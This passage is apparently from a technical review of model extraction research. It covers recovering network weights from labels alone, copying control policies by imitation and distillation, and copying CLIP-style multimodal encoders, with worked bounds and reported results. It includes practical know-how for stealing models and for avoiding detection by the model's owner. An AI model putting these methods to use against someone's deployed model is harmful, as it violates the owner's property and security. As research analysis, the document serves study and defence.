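Recovering weights from labels alone is much harder, because a copier who sees no scores can't measure a slope and can only find where the label changes, then look for bends in the boundary between two labels. In 2025, researchers presented a method that they said ran in polynomial time, meaning that its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) objected that this claim assumes every unit is on for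 half of all inputs. Real networks contain some units that are almost always on, which can make the attack fail. The paper also proposed a partial remedy, which uses the next layer to recover those units' weights, but this too was only theoretical at the time.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026), Ito, Miura and Todo carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. The target networks classified small images of digits or clothes and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack recovered every unit except those that were off for at least 99% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. Surrogates that Jagielski and colleagues trained to copy a different network matched its labels on only 60.2% of noise inputs.

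The attack used about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each network with six. A four-layer network has 13,546 parameters, so the counting formula at 16 bits per parameter gives a minimum of about 65,000 queries. The attack used roughly 80,000 times as many. Nearly all of these queries were used to find bends in the boundaries between labels, at about 265,000 queries per bend. For each bend, the copier has to locate a point precisely and then work out the direction of the boundary on both sides of it, in a space with 784 dimensions. The counting formula leaves out this kind of search, so it is a poor guide to how many queries an attack on a real network will take.

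Shi and Fu's results show that recovery can take far fewer queries when the copier sees precise numbers. For three of the Qwen blocks, they used about 28.5 million queries to recover 6.7 million parameters, or roughly four per parameter, while Ito and colleagues needed about 390,000 per parameter. The comparison isn't controlled, because a single block has a simpler structure than a whole network and returned 128 numbers at 64-bit precision. When Shi and Fu ran a Qwen block in BF16, as a real service might, the typical error was 4.6% and only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched the originals exactly.

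A copy's answers can agree closely with the target's even if its weights are wrong. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined weight recovery with training on the target's labels. When they stopped using the target's real weights to help find the signs, the signs became less accurate, but the finished copy still agreed closely with the target.

The networks that Ito and colleagues copied have more parameters than the Cart-Pole policies that Chen and colleagues imitated, so a small controller's size alone wouldn't protect it from exact recovery. But these exact-recovery methods work only if the copier can send any input, knows the number of layers and units, and gets answers computed at high precision. Someone who can only watch a controller at work doesn't choose its inputs and has to train a surrogate, which will make some errors.

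## Whether small errors grow when a copied policy acts

A surrogate policy's mistakes can make its later decisions harder, because each action helps determine the next state. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a racing game from recordings of a person driving. The person kept near the middle of the road, so most of the recorded images showed the road from there. When the program steered slightly wrong, the car drifted towards the edge and the next image looked unlike the ones in training. That made another mistake more likely, which took the car further out, and the car often left the road.

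Bagnell ruled out the usual explanations for poor learning. The program predicted the driver's steering almost as well on new recordings as on those it had trained on, and its simple linear model was good enough for the task. Even with more recordings, the car kept failing three or four times per lap. These results also apply to copied policies, because a surrogate learns from its target model as an imitation learner does from an expert.

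### Quadratic and linear growth

Suppose a policy runs for 200 steps and loses one point for each step that goes wrong. In the states that the target visits, the surrogate picks a different action 0.1% of the time. The chance that it makes at least one mistake in a run is at most 200 × 0.001, or 0.2. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the surrogate to a state it can't handle, and every later step goes wrong too, for a loss of up to 200 points. The expected loss is at most 0.2 × 200 = 40 points. For T steps and a mistake rate of ε, the bound is T²ε, so a run twice as long could lose four times as many points. Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived this quadratic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

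The figure of 40 is pessimistic, because a mistake halfway through a run can spoil only the second half. If mistakes are independent and the surrogate never recovers, the expected loss is about 19 points. Quadratic growth does occur in some problems, however. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. At an error rate of 0.1%, the paper's formula gives about 18 mistakes in 200 steps.

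If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected loss would be only 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 points. We can see when a policy gets close to this by considering runs in which the surrogate acts first and the target takes over partway through. Giving the surrogate one more step changes at most one action before the target takes over. If the surrogate makes a mistake there, the target has to recover from it, losing at most u points. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end, one step at a time, therefore adds at most uε points of expected loss per step, or uTε in total.

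With u = 1, the bound is 0.2 points. If recovering from a mistake loses ten points, the bound is 2. If the target can't recover at all, as when a pole has already fallen, u can be as high as 200 and the bound is 40 again. Linear growth therefore requires an environment where the target can recover from mistakes without losing many points. It also requires a stronger kind of accuracy, because ε now measures mistakes in the states that the surrogate itself reaches. A recording of the target doesn't show how often those mistakes will happen.

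### Asking about the surrogate's own states

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, collects training data from the states the learner itself reaches. It first trains a policy by behaviour cloning on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then runs this policy, and the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner visits. DAgger adds these pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process. For example, if a learner driving a car steers too close to the edge of the road, the next round of training includes the actions the expert would take to recover.

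Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The learned policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Ordinary cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes.

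In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy cloned from its play had no examples of what to do when Mario was pressed against one, and Mario often got stuck. The policy trained with DAgger learned to get free because it reached those positions during training and the expert supplied the action to take. This policy travelled an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

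The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, in which a program reads a word one letter at a time and uses its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. The program reached 83.6% accuracy when trained with correct previous letters and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. Only 26 of the 154 input features came from the previous guess, so a mistake changed the next input only slightly. How much errors compound therefore depends on how strongly a model's outputs affect its later inputs, as well as on its error rate.

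DAgger's guarantee holds only if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run and some policy available to the learner does well on all the states collected. The proof also assumes a training method with properties that deep networks don't generally have, although Bagnell reports that the approach often works without them.

### When the length of a run stops mattering

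Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that long runs are less of a problem for ordinary cloning than the quadratic bound suggests. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which trains the surrogate to give a high probability to each action that the target took. Language models train in the same way on text. For a target that always picks the same action in a given state, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the lost reward is at most

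8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the learner chooses among and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the run doesn't appear. For example, a learner choosing among a million policies would need about 3,060 demonstrations to be 99% sure of losing no more than 5% of the maximum reward. That is true whether each demonstration lasts 200 steps or 2,000. A real neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the example shows only how the formula works.

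The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. If the surrogate and target start in the same state and the same random events occur, their runs are identical until their first disagreement. The chance that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever policy is in control, so recordings of the target are enough to estimate it. If a candidate policy disagrees with the target somewhere in 5% of runs, about one demonstration in 20 will show a disagreement, however long the runs are. When a disagreement occurs, the surrogate can lose at most the whole reward, R.

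This is consistent with the 40-point bound, which takes the mistake rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, and a longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from. If each step can earn a point, R grows with the length of the run, so the points lost can grow linearly even though the share of the reward lost stays the same.

The result requires the surrogate to use one policy throughout the run, as nearly all practical systems do. If the surrogate had a separate policy for each step, longer runs would require more demonstrations. The set of candidate policies must also include the target. That is doubtful when the expert is a person, but more plausible in model extraction, where the target is a neural network and the copier can choose a network at least as large.

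Targets that act randomly are harder to copy. The guaranteed bound on the loss then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If each step also earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the run's length.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further restrictions on the set of policies, asking the expert about the learner's own states can't improve the worst case for a deterministic target. Their example has only two states, two actions and two possible policies. DAgger's success in the kart game is still consistent with this result, because an exact match isn't a realistic goal there. Steering takes continuous values, and a linear controller can't reproduce a person's steering exactly.

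The experiments varied the length of the task and scaled the reward so that runs of different lengths were comparable. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, task length did not affect the share of reward lost. In the Atari game BeamRider, longer runs gave slightly better results. The results for text generation were broadly the same, with some variation.

### Continuous actions and exponential growth

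The proof for whole runs requires the surrogate to choose exactly the same action as the target. That is possible with four game buttons, but a motor command is a real number, and a surrogate that returns 0.5001 instead of 0.5 does not match the target. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can approximate a smooth function very closely from examples and still almost never match it exactly. For continuous actions, how closely the surrogate follows the target over a whole run therefore depends on whether small differences grow.

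The learner receives recordings of a deterministic expert but can't query it or try out actions in the environment. It also doesn't know the system's dynamics, the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state. The system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it, so the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. If a disturbance shrinks by 10% at each step, about a third of it remains after ten steps. Imitation seems easy in this setting because the system itself corrects errors.

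Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can still grow exponentially if the surrogate's actions change smoothly with the state, it has no memory, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. For every learning method that produces such simple surrogates, there is a problem on which the surrogate's error when it acts is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the lowest error achievable on the expert's own states, where H is the number of steps. Growth of 5% per step multiplies an error by about 17,000 over 200 steps. The guaranteed growth stops at a level that depends on how smooth the surrogate is.

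The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. Each has a state of two numbers, x and y, and takes two action numbers, u and v. With one choice of the proof's adjustable parameter, the systems are:

- System 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, and next y = −0.75x + v
- System 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, and next y = v

Both systems settle towards zero if the actions are zero. In system 1, a positive x pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x back. The expert for system 1 uses u = −1.5x − 0.75y and v = 0.75x, while the expert for system 2 uses u = 0.875x − 0.75y and v = 0. In the recordings, x is always zero, so both experts appear to follow the same rule, u = −0.75y and v = 0. The recordings therefore don't show how either expert would respond to x.

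A surrogate that copies this rule must also respond in some way when x isn't zero, for example by adding ax to u. The rule's −0.75y term cancels the +0.75y in both systems, which removes the effect that pulled x back in system 1. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by −0.875 + a in system 2. These multipliers differ by 2.375, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more. Whatever a is, a small error in x grows by at least 18.75% per step in one of the systems, and the surrogate cannot distinguish the two systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate the policy poorly.

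To complete the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues add a separate region of states where the expert follows a function that can't be learned exactly from a limited number of examples. The surrogate's small error there moves x away from zero, which starts the multiplication.

The result covers any method that learns only from recordings and produces a simple surrogate, even if the method also knows the reward. It describes the worst problem in a specially built family, so it doesn't predict what happens to an ordinary robot. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but Foster and colleagues found no error growth there.

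### The exceptions

The construction fails if the surrogate lacks any one of the three kinds of simplicity. A surrogate with memory can use x's response to its first action to identify which system it is in and correct the error. A surrogate can also choose at random between the two possible corrections, whose size depends on the state. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, each attempt has an even chance of removing the error completely, but a series of wrong choices makes it much larger. A policy that switches abruptly between the two corrections as x changes also keeps the error within limits. These policies are tailored to the construction, and Simchowitz and colleagues call the evidence for more complex policies in general preliminary.

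Knowing the dynamics also helps, because the learner can then consider only policies that keep the system stable. If the recordings are spread out enough around the expert's usual path, ordinary cloning works, and its error grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. This result also requires smooth policies and an expert that can recover from disturbances, but the system needn't be stable on its own.

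For systems that are unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can double at every step, up to a limit, whatever method the learner uses and however complicated its policy is. The number of steps the theorem covers depends on how many dimensions the state has. By its formula, 48 dimensions are enough for a run of 200 steps, but with Walker2d's 17 it covers only four. This doesn't mean that errors stay small in systems with fewer dimensions.

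The researchers also trained several kinds of policy on their difficult stable system. As ordinary cloning continued, the policy's error fell on recordings it hadn't trained on but rose when it controlled the system. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies that chose one action at a time, because the stable system damped the random actions' effects. Close agreement with recorded actions is therefore weak evidence that a copied policy will work, and someone checking one would need to run it.

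### What a copier needs beyond recordings

A copier who buys a robot arm and films it working undisturbed has roughly the access that these theorems assume. A copier who can query the target at the surrogate's own states has more access, and the exponential lower bounds don't apply. In the two-system example, a single query can show the copier which correction to use, because at x = 0.1 and y = 0 the first expert outputs u = −0.15 and the second outputs u = 0.0875.

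DAgger turns this access into a general procedure, with the target as the expert. The copier runs the surrogate, sends each state it reaches to the target and trains the surrogate on the target's outputs. A human expert would have to label every state by hand, but a target model can do it automatically. The kart policy stopped falling after about 15,000 labels, or 50 minutes of driving at five commands a second. That was a linear controller on one track, so a robot arm might need many more.

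The copier needs both a way to query the target and a robot or simulator in which to run the surrogate. The extraction attacks described earlier each had only one of these. Chen and colleagues couldn't choose the target's states, but their surrogate practised in the game, so the bound doesn't apply to their attack. In *Stealthy Imitation*, the copier could send the target any state but had no environment, so it couldn't see where the surrogate's errors would lead.

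Querying states near the target's usual path may be enough, without first finding where the surrogate goes wrong. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise moves the system off course, and the recordings show how the expert brings it back. They then train the surrogate once, on these recordings combined with others made without noise.

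If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert can recover from disturbances, the surrogate's error in use is provably at most proportional to the length of the run times its error on the mixed recordings. This holds even for systems that are unstable without control, where no method could succeed in every case using the ordinary recordings alone. The noise moves the system furthest in the directions where it is most sensitive, which are also the directions in which a surrogate's errors would grow fastest. The recordings therefore contain the most information about how to recover from errors in those directions.

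In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, adding noise to the expert's actions during recording worked about as well as DAgger and another method that repeatedly consults the expert. Zhang and colleagues added noise that changed each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Surrogates improved when trained on the actions the expert intended, but failed badly when trained on the noisy actions. Including some recordings without noise also helped, because noisy recordings alone can miss details of how the expert behaves when undisturbed.

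Someone who owns a robot arm could make similar recordings by nudging the arm while it works, but they would have to capture the controller's commands, since the arm's movements would also include the effects of the nudges. With a query interface, the copier could send states slightly off the usual path and record the answers. Either way, the copier gets the missing information without an adaptive procedure like DAgger, so if the policy's owner looked only for repeated cycles of training and querying, they might not notice the copying.

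### Acting in chunks

Many robot policies choose several actions at once and carry them all out before observing the state again. Zhang and colleagues show that this practice, called action chunking, can prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable on its own, even though the robot can't respond to anything that happens during a chunk. In the difficult systems, a simple surrogate's errors grow because it keeps responding to them in the wrong way. Chunking interrupts these responses, which gives the system time to damp the error before the surrogate's next decision.

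With long enough chunks, the surrogate's error in use is provably at most a constant times its error on the expert's recordings, however long the run is. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities describing the system's stability and the policy's sensitivity, so fairly short chunks can be enough. One condition of the proof is that the surrogate's predicted actions must stabilise the system under the dynamics it implicitly assumes, even if those dynamics are wrong.

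In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, slightly longer action chunks greatly increased the success rate. The robot had to carry out the whole chunk to get this benefit; predicting many actions but using only the first before predicting again didn't help as much. The policies commanded positions for the robot's hand, and a separate fast controller moved the hand there, which makes the combined system stable. Chunking worked very badly on HalfCheetah, which has no such controller.

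Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into actions in a series of steps, also differ from the simple surrogates in the theorem. On the difficult system that Simchowitz and colleagues built, a diffusion policy had less compounding error than an ordinary cloned policy trained with squared error. Carrying out four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further, and it no longer grew exponentially. The expert had only one way of doing the task, so the diffusion policy's advantage didn't come from being able to learn several.

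These results weaken the argument that complicated robot outputs protect a model. A target that returns 50 actions at a time gives the copier more numbers per query and the data to train a surrogate that also predicts actions in chunks. For an arm with a fast position controller, that surrogate could be more reliable than one trained on single actions. For a walking robot that would fall without constant correction, the copier would probably need examples of recovery.

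### How developers copy their own policies

Developers have been distilling control policies with permission for more than a decade. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues copied Atari policies trained with DQN. They recorded each teacher's play and its estimated value for every available action, then trained a student on these records by supervised learning. The student trained only on states from the teacher's play, whereas DAgger also uses states the student reaches by acting.

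They compared three ways of using the teacher's answers. The first trained the student to match every estimate by minimising squared error. The second used only the teacher's best action, which is what an outsider watching the game would see. The third converted the estimates into probabilities with a softmax and trained the student to match those by minimising the KL divergence. The students had the same network design as their teachers. The table shows each student's score as a percentage of its teacher's.

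| Game | Squared error on estimates | Best action only | KL divergence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 33.9 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| Freeway | 99.4 | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 94.4 | 94.9 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 122.2 | 147.6 | 155.0 |

Squared error did worst even though it used all the teacher's estimates. If the teacher estimates 10.1 for left and 10.0 for right, and the student swaps them, the squared error is only 0.02, but the student takes the wrong action. Such close estimates are common in games, where one step often makes little difference to the total score.

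The KL method avoids this by exaggerating small differences. Rusu and colleagues divided the estimates by a temperature of 0.01 before applying the softmax, which turns a gap of 0.1 into odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the better action. Classifier distillation usually softens the teacher's probabilities instead. A student trained on action values rather than class scores needs a different loss or temperature, much as copied encoders did.

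Chen and colleagues argue that policies are harder to copy because the copier doesn't see their action scores. In the table, students that saw only the best action did 17 percentage points worse than the KL method in Breakout, but only two to seven points worse in the other games. Hiding the scores would therefore have given modest protection in three of the four games. However, these return ratios are a poor measure of fidelity, since a student that earns 155% of its teacher's total in Q*bert must be playing differently.

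Because Atari games are highly predictable, a student could in principle memorise sequences of moves. To prevent this, Rusu and colleagues started each test from a position that a human player had reached. Students trained only on the teacher's play still did well, so compounding error wasn't a serious obstacle in most of these games. This fits the later theory for discrete actions, although the experiment doesn't test it directly.

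The students could also be much smaller than their teachers. Across ten games, students with a quarter of the teacher's parameters scored higher than their teachers on average, and those with about a fifteenth scored roughly the same. The smallest had 62,000 parameters, 4% of the teacher's total, and averaged 84% of its score. A small network trained from scratch with DQN does considerably worse. Rusu and colleagues suggest that a large network helps in discovering a policy, but that the finished policy needs less capacity. A copier with a good policy to learn from may therefore need less computing power than the policy's owner did.

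One larger student learned all ten games from ten teachers and averaged 89.3% of their scores. Its results ranged from 32% in Space Invaders to 155% in Seaquest, so it copied some teachers poorly despite the high average.

*Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) applies the same approach outside games, to a controller in mobile networks. The student again learns from recorded states and the teacher's action values. The aim is a much smaller student that can still handle unfamiliar conditions.

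Later work on policy distillation has often let the student's actions determine which states it trains on. According to *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022), students do better when they control the game during distillation and occasionally take a random action. This may be because a deterministic teacher tends to revisit the same states, while the student visits different ones as its policy changes. The student also gets the teacher's answers for situations that its own mistakes create, as in DAgger.

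Developers of robot foundation models face the same choice. RPD queries the teacher at every step, so it can correct the student in the states the student reaches, while *SynthDemo-RL* leaves the student to correct its errors through its own practice. Someone copying a policy could also use the target only for a first set of demonstrations, then correct later errors with reinforcement learning, if they have a simulator and can measure reward.

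## Whether a copied multimodal encoder still links its modalities

CLIP, the image-and-text model whose image encoder Liu and colleagues copied, also has a text encoder that places sentences in the same space as images. Users can sort photographs into classes that nobody trained the model to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. They write a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and pick the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine with the photograph's vector.

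A full replacement for CLIP has to preserve these comparisons between images and text, not just group similar images together. Suppose, in two dimensions, the target puts the label "truck" at 0°, the label "car" at 40° and a photograph of a truck at 10°. If a surrogate rotates every image vector by 40° but leaves the labels in place, the angles between photographs stay the same, so a search for similar photographs still works. But the photograph of the truck is now at 50°, which is closer to "car" than to "truck", so the surrogate would mislabel it.

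Liu and colleagues tested their copy of CLIP's image encoder by training new classifiers on its vectors. This test would not detect such a rotation, so their results don't show whether the copy's vectors still matched CLIP's text vectors.

### Separate regions of one space

CLIP embeds images and text in a shared space, but *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that the two kinds of vector occupy completely separate regions of it, and called this separation the modality gap. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) measured cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 between different text prompts, and far lower ones between prompts and images. The right label for an image is therefore closer to it than the other labels are, but not especially close.

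A copier who tries to improve a surrogate by moving its image and text vectors closer together can make its predictions worse. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) points out that a prediction depends on the relative scores of the labels, which can change for the worse even as the average distance shrinks. For example, if the vectors are not rescaled to length one, adding a vector c to every image vector changes the score of a label with vector a by c·a, which differs between labels. Subtracting c from every label vector would close the average gap by the same amount, but it would change all the labels' scores for a given image equally and so preserve their order. The average distance between images and text is therefore a poor measure of whether a copy has kept the link between them.

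### How far a score can move

Let t be the target's vector for an image, s the surrogate's vector for the same image, and a and b the vectors of two labels, all of length one. The target's scores for the two labels differ by t·(a − b) and the surrogate's by s·(a − b), so the surrogate changes the gap by (s − t)·(a − b). A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the change is at most d × ‖a − b‖, where d is the distance between s and t.

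The distance between two vectors of length one is √(2 − 2 × cosine). If the surrogate's image vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the target's, the two are √0.04, or 0.2, apart. Two label vectors with a cosine of 0.8 are √0.4, or about 0.63, apart. The gap between the image's cosines with the two labels can therefore differ between the models by at most 0.2 × 0.63, or about 0.13. If the target scores "truck" above "car" by more than that, the surrogate also scores "truck" higher.

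Real models often leave little room for such a shift. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* that models like CLIP have only a small margin between the right and wrong class descriptions, so adding a competing label can change a prediction. If the margin is 0.005 and the labels are 0.63 apart, d would have to be below 0.008 to guarantee the same answer, which means a cosine above about 0.99997.

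The bound describes the worst case, in which the surrogate's error points exactly along the line between the two labels. If errors pointed in random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, the typical shift would be about 0.13/√512, or 0.006. A shift of that size toward the other label would still reverse a decision with a gap of 0.005. Real errors aren't random, so the actual shift may be larger or smaller. A cosine of 0.98 is a poor guide to how often two models choose the same label, so someone checking a copy would have to measure that agreement directly.

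The result also depends on how many labels the test includes. Ren and colleagues had one version of CLIP classify pictures of insects. It was right 81.2% of the time when choosing among five insect names, and 57.0% of the time after they added the names of 95 other things. A longer list includes closer competitors to the correct label, so a surrogate could agree with its target on a short list and often disagree on a long one.

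### Copying a graph foundation model

In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a surrogate can keep the link between modalities without learning from any text. Their target, GraphCLIP, connects text with graphs of related items, such as papers that cite one another or products that people buy together. Its graph encoder turns an item and its neighbourhood into a vector. To classify the item, a user compares this vector with the vectors of label sentences such as "a paper about deep learning".

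GraphCLIP's owner trained the graph encoder on neighbourhoods paired with written summaries. The copier had no summaries, but could send neighbourhoods to the graph encoder and see the vectors it returned. Xu and colleagues trained the surrogates only to minimise the squared distance between their vectors and the target's. They then paired each surrogate with GraphCLIP's text encoder and tested it on seven graphs that neither model had trained on.

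In the main experiment, the copier had unlimited queries and the graphs from the target's training data. The researchers tried three kinds of surrogate: GPS, which is the same type of network as the target, and the simpler GAT and GCN. The table gives averages over the seven test graphs.

| Surrogate | Parameters | Training time | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
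| GPS | 11.1 million | 5.0 minutes | 4.3 | 86% |
| GAT | 2.9 million | 2.3 minutes | 0.15 | 83% |
| GCN | 1.0 million | 1.8 minutes | 0.66 | 80% |

The target has 128 million parameters and took 56 hours to train. The GAT surrogate needed 0.07% of that time and was only 0.15 percentage points less accurate. These headline results leave out the price of the queries, and the small accuracy gap makes the copy look closer to the target than it was. The GAT surrogate chose a different label from the target for about 17% of items, but it was right on some items that the target got wrong, which offset much of the accuracy it lost elsewhere. The GPS surrogate agreed with the target most often but was the least accurate of the three.

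Xu and colleagues explain the success with a version of the margin calculation. They assume that the surrogate's vector is within ε of the target's for every queried item, and that every new item is within ε of some queried item under both encoders. The two models' vectors for a new item then differ by less than 3ε. When the models choose different labels, the surrogate scores its own choice above the target's by less than 3ε times the distance between the labels, or at most 6ε. They conclude that the models will agree if this bound is small enough. But the bound also has to be smaller than the target's own gap between the labels, and the 17% disagreement shows that the surrogate's errors were often larger than that gap.

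The method's most important assumption is that the text encoder is public and frozen. GraphCLIP's owner used an existing language model and didn't change it during training, so the copier could use the same one. The surrogate's label vectors therefore matched the original's exactly, and the copier had only one encoder to reproduce. Xu and colleagues say the method should work on any model with this design, including models for images, audio or 3D shapes. The method doesn't cover a model whose owner trains a private text encoder.

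### Few queries and unfamiliar graphs

The copier needed surprisingly few queries if they came from a suitable source. In this experiment, Xu and colleagues tested the surrogates on two graphs of academic papers and one of Wikipedia articles about computer science. The table shows the GAT surrogate's average fidelity.

| Source of the queries | 1,000 queries | 250 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
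| OGBN-ArXiv (computer science papers) | 82.9% | 78.6% | 73.2% |
| ArXiv-2023 (more recent computer science papers) | 76.6% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| PubMed (diabetes papers) | 64.3% | 62.8% | 50.9% |
| Mixture of all three | 78.3% | 74.6% | 64.3% |

One hundred queries from OGBN-ArXiv worked better than 1,000 from PubMed, even though the target had also been trained on PubMed. This supports Shafran and colleagues' view that the choice of inputs matters more than the number of queries. It also suggests that queries should resemble the items the copier wants to classify, and that data from the target's training set may not work. Surrogates trained only on Reddit users show the same pattern. The GCN version's fidelity was 93% on Instagram users but 37% on one of the graphs of papers.

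In another test, the copier didn't know what the target had trained on and queried it with three other public graphs, covering children's books, fitness products and computer science papers. Average fidelity fell from 86% to 83% for GPS, from 83% to 79% for GAT and from 80% to 68% for GCN. Most of the test graphs also contained papers or products, so the query data wasn't very different. None of the query graphs was a social network, and GCN's fidelity on Instagram was only 49%.

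The researchers also hid most of the training graphs from the copier, who saw the features of only 10% of the items (1% in the largest graph) and filled in missing features by averaging those of neighbouring items. The GPS surrogate's fidelity was 90%, up from 86% with complete data. Xu and colleagues don't explain the increase, but it suggests that the method can do better than it did in the main experiment.

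### When both encoders are private

CLIP's owner trained both of its encoders, and Google's Gemini Embedding 2 puts five kinds of input in one space. If an owner keeps all the encoders private but returns vectors for each kind of input, a copier can train a separate surrogate for each kind. All the surrogates learn to map inputs into the target's space, so their vectors should be comparable with one another even if the copier has no captioned images.

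However, errors in the label vectors now matter as well. If the text surrogate misplaces the two labels by distances e₁ and e₂, the gap between their scores can shift by up to

d × ‖a − b‖ + e₁ + e₂

With a cosine of 0.98 for every vector, this comes to 0.13 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.53. Label errors make up about three-quarters of the total, so the public text encoder in Xu and colleagues' study removed more than half of the worst-case error. In practice the errors may partly cancel, because shifting both labels by the same amount in the same direction doesn't change their order.

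The two surrogates must also share a coordinate system. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) note in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* that applying the same rotation to both encoders' vectors leaves every score unchanged. In the earlier example, rotating the labels by 40° as well would put "truck" 10° from the photograph again. For zero-shot classification, a pair of surrogates can therefore use any orientation, as long as both use the same one.

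Keeping the text encoder private and returning no text vectors may not hide the link between text and images. Gupta and colleagues compared independently trained models, including versions of CLIP from different developers. They subtracted each model's average vector, then used only image vectors to find a single rotation (possibly with a reflection) that approximately matched one model's image vectors to another's. The same rotation also approximately matched the text vectors.

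Gupta and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the match. In a model perfectly trained on this kind of task, the score of an image and a caption is the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict, plus a constant. Models trained on different selections of the same underlying data can therefore end up with nearly the same scores, if the images and texts are selected independently of each other. Gupta and colleagues prove that if two models' image-text scores agree on a small but suitable set of examples, the same rotation must relate the two image encoders and the two text encoders.

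This suggests that a copier with access to only a private image encoder could rotate a public model's text vectors into the private space. The copier wouldn't know the private model's average text vector, but correcting for it would add the same amount to every label's score, leaving their order unchanged. An approximate rotation could still change many decisions when the labels' scores are close. Gupta and colleagues propose using the rotation to upgrade a model without re-encoding stored data, and they mention implications for privacy but don't report an extraction attack.

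Earlier work had connected image encoders to CLIP's text in a similar way. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fitted a linear layer that converts another encoder's image vectors into CLIP's. Encoders trained only on ImageNet could then classify images using CLIP's label vectors, and they did better than CLIP in a few cases, particularly at recognising colours. *Zoom-shot* (2024) adds losses that involve text, on the grounds that images and text lie in different regions of the space, so learning from one modality misses part of it.

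Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of map used. A general linear layer can stretch or squash directions in which images hardly vary but text does, and this distortion would be hard to detect from image data. A rotation can't stretch or squash anything, so it has fewer ways to map text incorrectly.

### Which losses preserve the link

Developers who distil CLIP into smaller models usually train both encoders, so their work is the closest available evidence on copying two private encoders. In *TinyCLIP*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2023) compared four ways of training a student with about half the teacher's parameters. Each student started with some of the teacher's weights and was trained for one pass over 400 million image-text pairs. The table shows each student's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

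| What the loss compares | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Student's images with student's text, using the true pairs | 53.4% |
| Student's image-text scores with the teacher's scores | 55.5% |
| Student's images with teacher's text, and student's text with teacher's images | 55.3% |
| Student's images with teacher's images, and student's text with teacher's text | 19.2% |

The third loss never compares the student's image embeddings with its own text embeddings, yet the student still links the two modalities. Each student encoder learns to align its embeddings with those of the teacher's encoder for the other modality, so the student's two encoders also align with each other. This is good evidence that surrogate encoders trained separately can work together.

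Wu and colleagues attribute the last method's failure to the lack of a loss aligning the student's images and text, but the third loss doesn't compare the two directly either. A better explanation may be that the last loss is contrastive and leaves part of the student's image vectors undetermined. It only trains the student's vector for an image to score higher with the teacher's vector for the same image than with the teacher's vectors for other images. Any part of the score that is equal for all the teacher's images cancels out, so the student's image vectors can shift in directions that affect comparisons with text.

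Squared error doesn't leave this freedom, because it penalises displacement in any direction. Yang, An and colleagues (2023) found in *CLIP-KD* that squared error was the best single loss for distilling CLIP. They trained a small student on about 15 million image-text pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss, which compares the student's own images and text, and added different losses based on the teacher.

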